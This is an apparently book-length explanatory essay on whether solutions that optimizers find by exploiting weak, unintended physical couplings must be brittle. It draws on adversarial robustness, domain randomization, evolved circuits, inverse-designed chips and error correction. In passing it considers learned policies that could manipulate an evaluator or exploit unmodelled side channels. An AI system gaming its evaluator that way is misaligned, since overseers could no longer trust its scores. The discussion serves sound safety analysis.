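Tests that vary each condition independently can miss a solution that depends on many weak influences at once. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analyze a simple model of this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, a study of adversarial examples, which are inputs (including some physical objects) altered slightly to make a classifier err.

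In one model, a classifier has to guess a label $y$, which is +1 or −1. It has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and $m$ weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any one weak feature gives the right label 51% of the time. But their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. A search that selects for ordinary accuracy will therefore choose the weak features over the strong one.

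Independent noise barely affects this solution. If each weak feature moves by its own random amount, typically 0.06, the errors cancel and accuracy stays at 99.9%. Accuracy is still 98% when the noise is as large as the features' own variation. But if all the features shift by 0.06 towards the wrong label, their average is three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%.

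A cleverer classifier cannot escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier in this model has an ordinary accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$, its accuracy under the worst shift of this size is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. Training against the worst shift instead produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time, with or without the shift.

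This result partly supports the reply that such exploits are too brittle to matter. Worst-case scoring drives the search away from a collection of weak influences and lowers accuracy by only a few points. But this works only if the tests include the common shift. Also, the feature that survives is the strong one, which may not be the intended one, just as bribing the referee strongly influences a chess game but isn't the intended way to win it.

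The collapse to 0.1% requires an attacker who knows the right label and pushes against it. A hot day or a weak battery would move many components the same way regardless of the right label. In the model, such a shift produces wrong answers only for cases with one of the two labels, so accuracy falls to about 50%, which is still useless.

Current training methods do little to test for such shifts. In *Humanoid SRL* (2026), which covers humanoid robots with extra limbs, the simulator draws its randomized parameters independently at the start of each episode unless otherwise specified. Eight independent parameters all land in the worst quarter of their ranges only about once in 65,000 episodes, so a controller that always fails in those episodes loses almost nothing from its average score.

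### Passing the tests by luck

Even if the tests vary the right things, they sample only some of the possible conditions. Suppose a search produces 1,000 flawed designs, each of which works in a random half of all conditions. About 31 of them will pass five tests by luck, and about one will pass ten. With a million flawed designs, it takes 20 tests to get down to about one. A stronger search therefore finds more designs that only appear robust, but each doubling of the number of designs requires only one more test. This assumes that the tests are independent samples of the conditions of use. Testing five chips from one batch would count as fewer than five independent tests.

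Muratore and colleagues call the general effect the simulation optimization bias. If $\hat{F}_n(x)$ is the average score of solution $x$ over $n$ sampled conditions, the bias is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_x \hat{F}_n(x)\right] - \max_x F(x) \;\geq\; 0$$

The sample average is an unbiased estimate of performance for any one solution chosen in advance. But a search picks the solution with the highest sample average, and that solution probably benefited from a lucky sample. Its sample average therefore overestimates its true performance in expectation, by an amount that shrinks as $n$ grows.

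They illustrate this with a passenger in a catapult who does not know whether the planet is Mars or Venus and has to set the spring to minimise the expected height of the flight. The planets differ in gravity, and the catapults in stiffness and initial extension. If the passenger simulates a random sample of planets and Mars comes up too often, the chosen setting will suit Mars too well. By their calculation, the best setting for a sample of 30 leads to a flight about 0.9 metres higher in reality.

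Their remedy is to train more controllers on fresh samples of conditions and measure how much they outperform the current candidate on those samples. If the gap is too large, the procedure starts again with a bigger sample. This limits the expected loss only for new conditions from the same distribution. On real machines that balance a ball or a pole, controllers trained on a single simulated model failed in all but two trials, although they had solved the tasks in simulation. Controllers trained on randomized models worked in most cases.

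Random sampling is inefficient when only a few conditions matter. Thompson noted that most faults may leave a given circuit unharmed, so testing a random selection rewards circuits that happen not to be tested on the serious ones. He suggested evolving the tests alongside the circuits, as Daniel Hillis had done with programs that sort numbers. Hillis scored test cases by how well they exposed flaws in the sorters, which worked better than just varying the cases. Evolving the tests brings the average result closer to the worst case without trying every condition, but the search still covers only the kinds of test that someone has provided.

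### Randomized training for walking robots

Roboticists call this kind of training domain randomization, where a "domain" is one version of the simulated world. According to *FADA* (2026), the technique is now standard for humanoid robots, but randomizing over broad ranges often produces an overly conservative policy (the trained controller). Designers therefore have a reason to keep the ranges moderate. In *M3imic* (2026), for instance, friction varies from 0.1 to 1.6 during training, while the mass of the robot's base changes by at most 1.2 kg.

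*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes randomization as quite successful at moving policies from simulation to real machines. The theory is incomplete, because the known bounds on performance loss apply only to controllers with a finite set of actions, but most robots can vary their movements continuously.

A simulator can vary only what its physics includes. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, compared humanoid policies across four simulators. The policies had to imitate recorded human movements, and each of the first three simulators produced its own policy. Their success rates were:

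| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in Genesis | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32% | 23% | 50% |
| IsaacSim | 14% | 96% | 60% | 4% |
| Genesis | 4% | 72% | 100% | 12% |

All four programs simulate the same robot under nominally the same physics, and Lei and colleagues matched their settings as closely as they could. The policies still depended on details of the simulator they were trained in. Training in the first three simulators at once raised success in MuJoCo, which none of the policies had encountered, to about 56%. This was much higher than training in either of two of those simulators alone, but only six points higher than training in IsaacGym alone. On one movement, ordinary randomization within a single simulator gave 10% success in MuJoCo, while training across three gave 100%.

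They also offer a proof that a mixture of simulators comes closer to reality than any single one, but it assumes that some mixture's physics is closer to reality than any single simulator's. Mixing simulators does not restore a coupling that all of them leave out.

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tried to cover physical effects that nobody had listed. They show that randomizing a simulator's parameters amounts to adding forces at the robot's joints, limited to patterns that the simulator's equations allow. Their method instead adds forces from a small neural network with new random weights in each episode. These forces can follow much more varied patterns, and nobody has to specify which physical effects they represent.

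They tested this by adding springs that were absent from training to the simulated joints and commanding the robot to walk at 0.8 metres per second. With the policy trained using ordinary randomization, the robot had reached 0.42 metres per second without the springs but made no progress with them. With the policy trained using random networks, it slowed from 0.83 to 0.36. On a soft gym mat, a real robot fell with every policy trained using ordinary randomization and got across with every policy trained using the new method. On the laboratory floor, it walked about equally well with both kinds.

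So a designer can prepare a policy for some effects without foreseeing them, which weakens the objection that Jakobi's method can only be as good as the designer's list. But this approach still relies on a list, though its few entries are very broad. The random forces act only at the joints and on the robot's body, and the approach did not vary sensor errors, for example.

These experiments are also better evidence about what robust policies stop depending on than about what they use instead. Their simulators offer a policy few ways to score well except by moving as its designers intended. They contain no evaluator that a policy could manipulate and no nearby computer whose oscillating signal it could use, so the normal walking of robust policies is little evidence about what a search would find if it had such options.

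Some training methods also adjust the distribution of test conditions as they go. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, warns against choosing the conditions that maximize the simulated score, because this may make the task easier instead of improving the policy. In the tolerance example, an optimizer could reduce $s$ rather than increase $w$.

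## Telling a careless search from an inherently fragile coupling

An evolved oscillator may stop working on another chip because the physical effect behind it varies too much between chips for any circuit to rely on. Or the effect may be usable, and the search may have settled on a bad way of using it because it tested candidates on only one chip. The failure alone is therefore not enough evidence for the second claim of the brittleness reply, that exploits fail because their couplings are weak.

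Brittleness is search-induced if it arises because the search tested too few conditions or had no model of the mechanism. It is intrinsic if it remains for every design that uses the coupling, unless somebody adds further resources such as a reference signal or shielding. With $f(x, d)$ for performance as before, let $X_c$ be the set of all solutions that use coupling $c$. The brittleness is intrinsic if

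$$\max_{x \in X_c} \; \min_{d} \; f(x, d)$$

is low, where $d$ covers the whole operating range. In other words, even the most tolerant design that uses the coupling fails somewhere. (Chaos and opponents who adapt can cause failures of other kinds that no search removes.)

### Keeping the coupling and changing the search

Under this definition, researchers can look for the source of a brittle solution's fragility by searching again for a solution that uses the same coupling, this time testing candidates under more conditions or giving the search a model of the mechanism. If the fragility goes away, it was search-induced. If it stays, they can add a reference such as a clock. If only the reference helps, the fragility was probably intrinsic, and a dependable version needs the reference.

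Finding even one design that uses the coupling and tolerates variation proves that the earlier brittleness came from the search. However many searches fail, a better one might still succeed, so showing that the coupling is inherently fragile requires a physical argument that applies to every possible design.

A search for a tolerant design can also easily lose the coupling. The tolerant circuit that Thompson and Layzell evolved with a clock no longer used the unmodelled timing effect, so its tolerance doesn't show whether that effect could be made dependable.

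### Two weaknesses of the tone discriminator

Thompson's original circuit did worse in another region of its chip, where a closely related circuit worked almost perfectly. The two presumably kept time in the same way. If so, the timing effect was usable in both regions, and the original circuit did worse in the new one only because evolution had never tested it there. Its sensitivity to position therefore appears to come from the search rather than the coupling.

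But nobody showed that any single circuit was perfect in both regions. Thompson would have seen the same results if every circuit had to fit its own patch of silicon and the population happened to contain one for each. Then no design would tolerate the move, and the brittleness would be inherent, although easy to work around. Scoring all 50 circuits in both regions would have helped settle this.

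The temperature drift is more plausibly intrinsic, because the circuit had no time reference except its own components. If heating sped up every process in the circuit by the same factor, the hot circuit would behave exactly like a faster version of the cool one, and the frequencies it separates would rise by that factor, whatever arrangement of cells evolution had produced. This argument fails to the extent that different components drift by different amounts, because a circuit could then use one drift to offset another.

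Even if the drift was intrinsic, the errors it caused may not have been. The circuit's output was steadily low for some tones and steadily high for others, but it was unsteady in a band between them, whose edges were a factor of 2.8 apart. The task's two tones were a factor of ten apart, so the band could move by a factor of about 3.6 before it had to reach one of them. The circuit made errors both when heated and when cooled, so the band apparently moved slightly more than that. A circuit with the same drift and a narrower band would have had more room, up to a factor of ten for a perfectly sharp threshold. Evolution never tested candidates at those temperatures, so there was no selection pressure to narrow the band.

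### Radio chips designed with a model

Thompson's search worked by trial and error on the chip, without a model of it. Some newer searches use very good models and produce designs in which everything interacts with everything else. These designs are in-domain solutions, because their makers want them to use electromagnetic fields or light, but they still show whether a design that gives up the usual separation into parts has to be fragile.

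Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals of phones and car radars. Engineers usually assemble them piece by piece from standard circuits and electromagnetic structures such as antennas and signal splitters. In 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras instead divided a patch of chip up to half a millimetre wide into as many as 25 × 25 pixels and used a search to set each pixel to one of two states. The largest grid allows about $10^{188}$ layouts. Sengupta describes the method as treating the chip "as a single artifact", according to Wireless Design Online's *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (2025).

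According to *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways*, a summary of the work, the researchers simulated many layouts and trained neural networks to predict from an image of a layout how it would scatter and radiate signals. They then generated 4,000 random layouts, kept those whose predicted properties came closest to the target, altered these at random to make 4,000 more, and repeated the process. One design took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

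The team fabricated a handful of the designs, and these performed much as the networks had predicted, though the summary doesn't give the size of the difference between predicted and measured performance. Some of the designs contradicted engineers' rules of thumb, and Sengupta says that humans cannot really understand them. He also says that the AI makes faulty arrangements that people have to correct, so the handful that worked may not be typical of what the search produces.

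Evolved circuits often failed when moved from simulator to hardware, but these radio chips worked. This is probably because physicists know the equations for electromagnetic fields, so the training simulations included the interactions between pixels, whereas no model included Thompson's timing effect. The chips suggest that an odd design can work as predicted if the model covers the couplings it uses. They don't show how heat or differences between copies would affect such a design.

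Later work has expanded the range of designs more than it has added evidence on tolerance. The references in *K-TRAIL* (2026), a study of AI-generated radio circuits, list two follow-ups from Sengupta's group: power amplifiers for 30 to 120 GHz in 2025, and low-noise amplifiers in 2026 whose style can range from classical to non-intuitive. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) describes a separate project that produced amplifiers with over 30% power efficiency. In *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026), a network's predictions for pixelated structures closely match a full electromagnetic simulation. This shows the network is a good substitute for the simulator, which is a weaker result than agreement with a physical amplifier.

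### The same photonic device, designed twice

Photonic chips, which guide light through patterned silicon, provide the closest thing to a controlled version of the test. Engineers sometimes let an optimizer choose the pattern, a method called inverse design. The optimizer simulates the light, calculates how each part of the pattern affects the result, and adjusts the pattern. Many of the resulting designs work in simulation but perform badly once made, because manufacturing rounds corners and removes small features.

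Khan, Hammood and colleagues (2024), in *Fabrication-Aware Inverse Design With Shape Optimization For Photonic Integrated Circuits*, designed the same devices with and without a model of the manufacturing process. Let $p$ be the shape the optimizer draws, $g(p)$ the shape the manufacturing process is predicted to produce, and $F$ the device's performance. Ordinary inverse design maximizes $F(p)$, while theirs maximizes $F(g(p))$. The materials, optics and adjustable parameters were the same, so only the search differed.

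One device was a converter that passes light from a row of separate silicon slivers, spaced more closely than the light's wavelength, into a solid channel. In simulation, ordinary inverse design reduced the loss to 0.8% of the light for a perfectly made device. But after the first few rounds, further gains for the perfect device did not improve the predicted performance of the manufactured one. The predicted loss was 17.5% with deep-ultraviolet lithography, which is much cheaper for mass production but blurs fine detail. Including the process model in the search reduced that loss to 2.5%.

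Khan and colleagues then made and measured the converters. The process model cut the measured loss from 1.8% to 0.8% for converters made with an electron beam, which can draw finer detail, and from 26% to 13% for those made with deep-ultraviolet lithography. It slightly improved a second device, a simple splitter with smoother outlines, when made with the ultraviolet process, but not when made with the electron beam.

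So the search caused about half of the converter's loss in the ultraviolet case. The other half is not necessarily intrinsic, since the measured 13% was far above the predicted 2.5% and a more complete model might remove some of the difference. The comparison also could not have revealed an error in the model of the ultraviolet process, because Khan and colleagues imitated that process by distorting the designs with their own model and then making the distorted shapes on the electron-beam machine.

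### Random errors and heat

The process model in these experiments predicts distortions that are the same every time. To account for random differences between copies, the optimizer has to evaluate many versions of each design. *BOSON⁻¹* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2024) maximizes the expected performance over variations in lithography focus, etching and temperature.

Earlier methods optimized each shape together with a slightly fattened and a slightly thinned version. Ma and colleagues argue that this improves robustness only marginally, because real etching errors vary from place to place across a device. Testing every combination of errors would be too slow, since ten sources of error at three levels each would take 59,049 simulations per candidate. They instead vary the sources one at a time, which would take 21 simulations, and add a search for bad cases. On three benchmark devices, under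 the variations they modelled, their method improved performance after fabrication by an average of 74.3% over earlier methods.

Their temperature model also gives an example of a drift that a better shape would not remove. The refractive index of silicon, which determines how fast light travels through it, is about 3.48 and rises by 0.00018 per degree. Over 12 degrees, the index rises by 0.06%. This hardly affects a splitter that handles a broad range of wavelengths, but a filter that picks out one wavelength near 1,550 nanometres would shift by about a nanometre. If the filter has to be accurate to a tenth of a nanometre, reshaping the silicon will not help much as long as the light travels mainly through silicon. The filter needs something else, such as a heater with a thermometer or a second material whose index drifts the other way.

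Results from manufacturing are mixed. *Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* (2019) reports four inverse-designed devices, each made on three separate pieces of silicon by standard photolithography. The search had excluded features too small for the process. Differences between the copies were about as large as the measurement uncertainty of ±0.6 decibels, or roughly 14%, so moderate variation could have gone undetected. *Inverse-Designed Silicon Nitride Nanophotonics* (2025) experimentally verified inverse-designed filters and resonators. Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reports that their mirrors reflected up to 98.5% of the light, and that the researchers had limited how sharply the structures could curve.

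*Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (2026), a review, says that methods that account for manufacturing have helped inverse design move into industry. But *End-to-End Physical Design Automation Flow for Yield-Optimized Inverse-Designed Large-Scale Electronic-Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2026) still describes inverse-designed devices as highly sensitive, with low yields, and says that small errors in a few critical places can ruin a device even when the overall shape is nearly right. This is compatible with the other results if many designers still use searches that ignore manufacturing, or if their models leave out some of the errors that matter.

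### Neural networks on imprecise chips

Analog chips for neural networks show how much training under varied conditions can achieve without measuring each chip. A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results. An analog chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny memory element. When inputs arrive as voltages, the currents through the elements add up to the required sum. This saves energy, but the chip cannot set the conductances exactly, they drift afterward, and every reading contains noise.

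Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, ran eleven networks on simulated chips of this type. They based the simulation on measurements of real memory elements, and its multiplications were off by about 15%. First they transferred the ordinary weights unchanged and adjusted only some scaling factors. Then they retrained the networks with simulated noise, drift and other imperfections, so that the weights would work despite them. The table gives the error rates, in percent, for five of the networks.

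| Network and task | Digital computer | Analog, ordinary weights, after 1 hour | Analog, retrained, after 1 hour | Analog, retrained, after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, small images (10 classes) | 5.8 | 11.7 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| WideResNet-16, small images (100 classes) | 20.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-50, large images | 23.9 | 32.5 | 24.8 | 27.2 |
| DenseNet-121, large images | 25.6 | 47.4 | 28.2 | 36.1 |
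| RNN-T, speech | 11.8 | 28.2 | 12.4 | 13.3 |

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Rasch and colleagues use a normalized accuracy,

$$A = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{analog}} - \varepsilon_{\text{digital}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{chance}} - \varepsilon_{\text{digital}}}$$

where each $\varepsilon$ is an error rate and $\varepsilon_{\text{chance}}$ is that of random guessing. A network that loses nothing scores 100%, and one reduced to guessing scores zero. After an hour, all eleven retrained networks scored above 96%, and five scored above 99%. Before retraining, the speech network in the table had scored 81% and DenseNet-121 had scored 71%.

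Most of the damage therefore came from the search, since different weights tolerated the same imperfections. Rasch and colleagues trained each network without data on any particular chip, so the same weights can go onto many chips. Still, some large image networks became noticeably less accurate when as few as 0.02% of the memory elements were stuck at their highest value, although elements stuck at zero did little harm. DenseNet-121 also kept getting worse as the conductances drifted.

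These networks learned to tolerate hardware quirks, whereas Thompson's circuit used one. The result shows that training can make a computation dependable on unreliable parts. It is weaker evidence that training can do the same for a computation that works only because of an effect that differs from part to part.

### Mortal computation

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton described computations of the second sort, in systems that learn by using unknown properties of their own hardware, such as variations in how its parts are connected. What such a system learns is "only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). Hinton called this mortal computation because it dies with the hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, since another computer can run the same program. *Mortal Computation* (2023) adds that a system's behavior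 and "quirks" also disappear when its hardware fails.

This is a better case for intrinsic brittleness than any of the failed oscillators. A solution whose advantage comes from a property that only one device has must lose that advantage on other devices. More testing can only lead the search to a different solution.

One reply is that a learning system doesn't have to depend on such properties. The retrained analog networks work on simulated chips whose exact imperfections nobody knew in advance. But those chips share a wiring plan and differ only in their errors, while Hinton meant hardware whose connections differ in large, unknown ways. The networks' success shows that imprecise analog hardware doesn't by itself make a computation mortal, but not that hardware as irregular as Hinton's could run the same weights.

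Kleiner distinguishes two readings of mortal computation, which suggest another reply. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer does not fully know, so someone who measured the hardware well enough could reproduce it elsewhere. On the ontic reading, the hardware does something beyond the standard mathematical model of a computer, and a better description might not be enough to run it as a program. Even then, the effect could be dependable if manufacturers could build many devices that share it. Kleiner defines immortal computations as those made up of standard operations, such as those in a processor's instruction set, that every suitable device can carry out. On this definition, computations are portable because devices share an agreed reference, much as timing was dependable in Thompson and Layzell's later circuit because it had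 a clock.

The most important reply is that Hinton's argument applies to learned parameters, not to the procedure that learns them. His proposal needs a procedure that works on every piece of hardware, even though it learns different parameters on each. Thompson's population, for instance, recovered after a little more evolution in its new region. An optimizer that can adjust its solution to each device through such per-instance calibration does not need parameters that transfer between devices.

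Calibration takes work, access to the device, and time to make mistakes on it. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey, notes that analog chips suit networks with fixed weights because the work of calibrating the chips can be spread over long use, while training on such chips remains an open problem. An optimizer that gets one attempt on an unfamiliar device has neither the access nor the time to calibrate, so for that attempt a mortal solution is as useless as Hinton's argument implies.

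## How a weak coupling can be made dependable

Engineers can get dependable results from a faint, variable or easily disturbed effect in several ways if they have more than one attempt or other resources. In the cases below, the engineers meant to use the effects, so these are not exploits, but the same methods would work outside an intended domain.

### Repetition and coding

Suppose a weak coupling carries a signal only 1% as large as the noise. A sender sets the signal to $+s$ for yes or $-s$ for no, and every reading adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 100s$. A single reading has the right sign 50.4% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But averaging $N$ readings leaves the signal unchanged and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. If the noise is independent from one reading to the next, the average has the wrong sign with probability

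$$P_{\text{error}} = Q\!\left(\frac{s\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a normally distributed quantity lands more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean. For 90,000 readings, $z$ is 3 and the error is about 0.13%. (If the sender can only switch the signal on or off, the two levels are half as far apart, and the same accuracy takes 360,000 readings.)

GPS receivers can recover a satellite signal that reaches the ground with roughly a hundredth of the power of the noise in the receiver. The basic civilian signal spreads each bit of data over 20,460 steps of a known pattern, and the receiver adds up how well the incoming signal matches its own copy of the pattern.

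The main drawback of relying on repeated readings is the time they take, which grows with the square of the ratio of noise to signal. If the signal is one millionth as large as the noise, each answer needs nine trillion readings, which take 104 days at a million readings a second.

Repetition also never removes the errors completely. Reducing them to one in a million takes about 226,000 readings per answer, and each further reduction takes more. It might seem that near-perfect communication over a noisy channel must be endlessly slow. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved in 1948 that it need not be. Every channel has a capacity, measured in bits per use. At any rate below the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as the sender likes, provided that the messages are long enough. Above it, no code can. For the channel here,

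$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1.0001) \approx 0.00007 \text{ bits per reading}$$

or one bit for about every 13,900 readings.

With plain repetition, a bit comes out wrong whenever the noise in its own readings happens to outweigh the signal. A better code makes each reading depend on many bits of the message. Any two messages then differ in a large share of the readings, so noise could turn one into the other only by distorting readings across the whole transmission. At a million readings a second, sending a 256-bit message with 90,000 repetitions per bit takes 23 seconds and leaves a 29% chance that at least one bit is wrong. Shannon's limit for a message of that size is about 3.6 seconds, although practical codes need somewhat longer.

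Weakness alone therefore makes a coupling slow rather than unreliable, which counts against the second claim of the brittleness reply. Averaging could probably have helped Thompson's tone discriminator too. When it was hot, its output was wrong only a small fraction of the time, and a half-second burst of the fast tone contains about 5,000 pulses. An extra stage that took the majority output over the burst would have given the right answer.

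All this assumes that the noise is independent across readings. A shared error does not average out, just as a common shift defeated the classifier that relied on many weak features. If the readings share one random offset whose standard deviation equals the signal (1% of the noise), the error rate never falls below 16%, however many readings there are. A sender who suspects a constant offset can cancel it by transmitting every signal twice, the second time reversed, and having the receiver subtract the second reading from the first. This does not reduce accuracy for a given number of readings. But the sender must know what kind of error the readings share, and the method fails if the offset changes between the two transmissions.

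### Searching again on the spot

Averaging doesn't help once a device has changed so much that the solution stops working, but calibrating each device individually can. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues tried this in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), using chips at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which wanted electronics for places like the surface of Venus.

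Their chip had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors that 44 switches could connect in different ways. About 5,000 bits set all the switches. A separate processor ran an evolutionary search, loading each candidate into the chip and comparing its output with a target waveform. Many tests took under two milliseconds, so a run of 100 to 200 generations took 20 seconds, compared with weeks for Thompson's.

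The team first evolved each circuit at room temperature, then blew hot air onto the chip until the circuit failed, and restarted the search at that temperature. A rectifier, which passes only half of each wave, recovered at 280 °C. The recovered circuit's total error was about 6,000 on the team's scale, compared with 4,500 for the original circuit at room temperature and an average of 100,000 for the first random candidates. An amplifier recovered at 245 °C.

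Evolving a new circuit at 230 °C only partly restored a filter meant to pass a 1 kHz tone and block a 10 kHz one. At room temperature, the original circuit amplified the 1 kHz tone by a factor of 1.4, and its output fell by a factor of about five when the frequency rose tenfold. At 230 °C, it passed the 1 kHz tone at a quarter of its strength, and its output fell by a factor of only 1.6 over the same range. The circuit evolved at 230 °C amplified the 1 kHz tone by a factor of 1.1, but its output still fell by a factor of only 2.2.

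Above 280 °C the switches acted as fixed resistors whatever voltage the processor applied, so no search could succeed. The processor stayed at room temperature throughout. Calibration therefore makes one component dependable by relying on another that already is. Kumar (2005), in *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, calls this the remaining problem with such systems, since the part that repairs the circuit must not degrade much itself. He describes tests of candidates for that part from −180 to 120 °C.

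It also requires a correct target to compare with and a setting where mistakes do no harm, since a 20-second run tries about 10,000 circuits and most of them are bad. Doing some of the work beforehand reduces this need. *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* (Stoica, 2004) proposes covering a wide temperature range with several evolved circuits, each good for a small part of it. Keymeulen and colleagues add that a spacecraft could carry such circuits in memory. It would still have to detect when to switch circuits, but it would not have to search for new ones.

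### Balancing a telescope on sunlight

Calibration suits a device that holds its setting for a while after adjustment. When a disturbance keeps pushing a system away from its target, the usual method is feedback, which repeatedly measures the deviation and counteracts it.

NASA's Kepler telescope looked for planets by watching for slight dips in starlight, so it had to point very steadily. It turned and steadied itself with reaction wheels, heavy wheels whose spin pushes the spacecraft the other way. Two of them failed four years into the mission. As Sobeck recounts, the remaining two could control only two axes, and the thrusters were not designed for accurate pointing.

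Sunlight was the only force disturbing the telescope. It presses on a surface with a few millionths of a newton per square metre, which is enough to turn a spacecraft slowly. The wheels had absorbed this push, but now one axis had no working wheel. The team pointed the telescope along the plane of its orbit, so that sunlight fell evenly on both sides of the solar panels and the pushes balanced. NASA describes this as exploiting the disturbance instead of fighting it. The mission resumed under the name K2 and had found its first planet by December 2014.

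The balance was unstable. Van Cleve (2015), in *That's How We Roll*, compares it to balancing a pencil on its point, with small thruster firings every six hours to stop it from tipping. A simple model shows why the interval matters. Suppose deviations grow by a factor $g$ between corrections, each correction leaves an error of at most $m$ because the sensors are imperfect, and new disturbances add at most $e$. The deviation before the next correction is then at most

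$$gm + e$$

If deviations double every six hours, $g$ is 2 with six-hourly corrections but 16 with daily ones, and $e$ grows as well. A better sensor reduces $m$, but $g$ depends only on the physics and on how quickly the feedback responds. Fast enough feedback can hold a system in a position it would not keep by itself.

This dependability came with a narrower operating range. Spaceflight Now reports that the telescope could see only a narrow band of stars and had to move to a new field every two or three months to keep sunlight out of the camera. The corrections also used fuel, which JPL expected to last two to three years.

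Engineers had always known about sunlight pressure and had designed the wheels to counter it, so K2 did not depend on an unmodelled effect, as Thompson's circuit did. K2 was new in using that pressure to help keep the spacecraft steady.

### Letting the Sun do the braking

Feedback doesn't require a complete model of a disturbance. But with an accurate enough model, engineers can plan around an effect before they encounter it, and sometimes use it.

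Simple plans for a flight to the Moon consider two bodies at a time. First they treat the spacecraft as if only Earth pulled on it, and later as if only the Moon did. They leave out the Sun, which is reasonable near Earth because the Sun pulls on Earth and the spacecraft almost equally. Only the difference matters. As a fraction of Earth's pull on a spacecraft at distance $r$, it is at most about

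$$2\,\frac{M_{\text{Sun}}}{M_{\text{Earth}}}\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^3$$

where $R$ is the distance from Earth to the Sun, 150 million km, and the ratio of the masses is about 333,000. In a low orbit this is one part in 15 million. At the Moon's distance it is about 1%, and at 1.5 million km it is two thirds. Whether the coupling is weak depends on where the spacecraft goes, and the usual routes never go where it is strong.

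A low-energy transfer uses the Sun's gravity to reduce the braking a spacecraft needs at the Moon. The spacecraft flies one to two million km from Earth, about four times as far as the Moon, and spends weeks there while the Sun's pull reshapes its orbit. It then falls back and meets the Moon at a lower relative speed. Edward Belbruno and James Miller worked out such a route for Hiten, a Japanese probe that did not carry enough propellant to reach lunar orbit in the usual way. Hiten flew it in 1991. The trip took about five months instead of three days, and the Moon temporarily captured the probe without a braking burn. Such routes can reduce the engine burns needed after leaving low Earth orbit by almost 25%.

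Hiten's controllers had little choice of route, but the planners of NASA's twin GRAIL probes did. According to AIAA Houston's *GRAIL Takes A Roundabout Route To Lunar Orbit*, the rocket could have delivered the probes in three or four days. The planners chose a route that took nearly four months in 2011 because it offered 42 consecutive launch days, gave engineers time to check the spacecraft, and appreciably reduced the braking needed at the Moon.

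Torchia's *Analysis of Low-Energy Lunar Transfers in a High-Fidelity Dynamics Model* reports that these routes are highly susceptible to small changes in trajectory. That sensitivity need not make them brittle, because it also lets a small, early push correct a large error. Engineers can steer some chaotic systems in the same way. Each GRAIL probe followed a route found with the model and used feedback to stay on it, making three corrections on the way.

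Unlike averaging and calibration, modelling can work on the first attempt, but only if someone has already identified the effect. Physicists had known the laws of gravity for three centuries, whereas Thompson and Layzell spent months looking for their circuit's timer without finding it.

### Shielding quantum computers and correcting what gets through

Quantum computers combine most of these methods. They store information in qubits, physical systems that are easily disturbed by heat, stray fields and unwanted interactions with their neighbours. Builders isolate the qubits as well as they can, for example by cooling a superconducting chip to within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero or by holding charged atoms in a vacuum. Even so, Google's *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) notes that the best machines with many qubits had only recently reached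 a 99.9% success rate for two-qubit operations. Many applications need fewer than one error in ten billion.

Error correction closes the gap by spreading the information of one "logical" qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures whether neighbouring qubits agree, without reading the stored information itself, and a program called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred. The size of the code is its distance $d$, and it takes about $d/2$ errors in a bad arrangement to defeat it. If errors are independent, the logical error rate follows

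$$\varepsilon_d \propto \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{thr}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2}$$

where $p$ is the physical error rate and $p_{\text{thr}}$ is a threshold that depends on the code. If $p$ is half the threshold, adding 2 to the distance halves the logical error rate. If $p$ is twice the threshold, the same step doubles it, because the extra qubits bring in errors faster than the code can remove them. Correction cannot replace isolation, but once isolation is good enough, it can improve reliability enormously.

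Google's result, published in a journal in December 2024, was the first to show a quantum processor operating clearly below the error threshold for this type of code. Each step up in code distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits, made an error in 0.143% of cycles, and preserved its information 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit did.

In October 2026, the company Quantinuum reported a much larger factor. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used charged atoms and a different code, and each step cut errors about twelvefold. They estimate five errors per million cycles at distance 7, but they saw only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be half or double their estimate.

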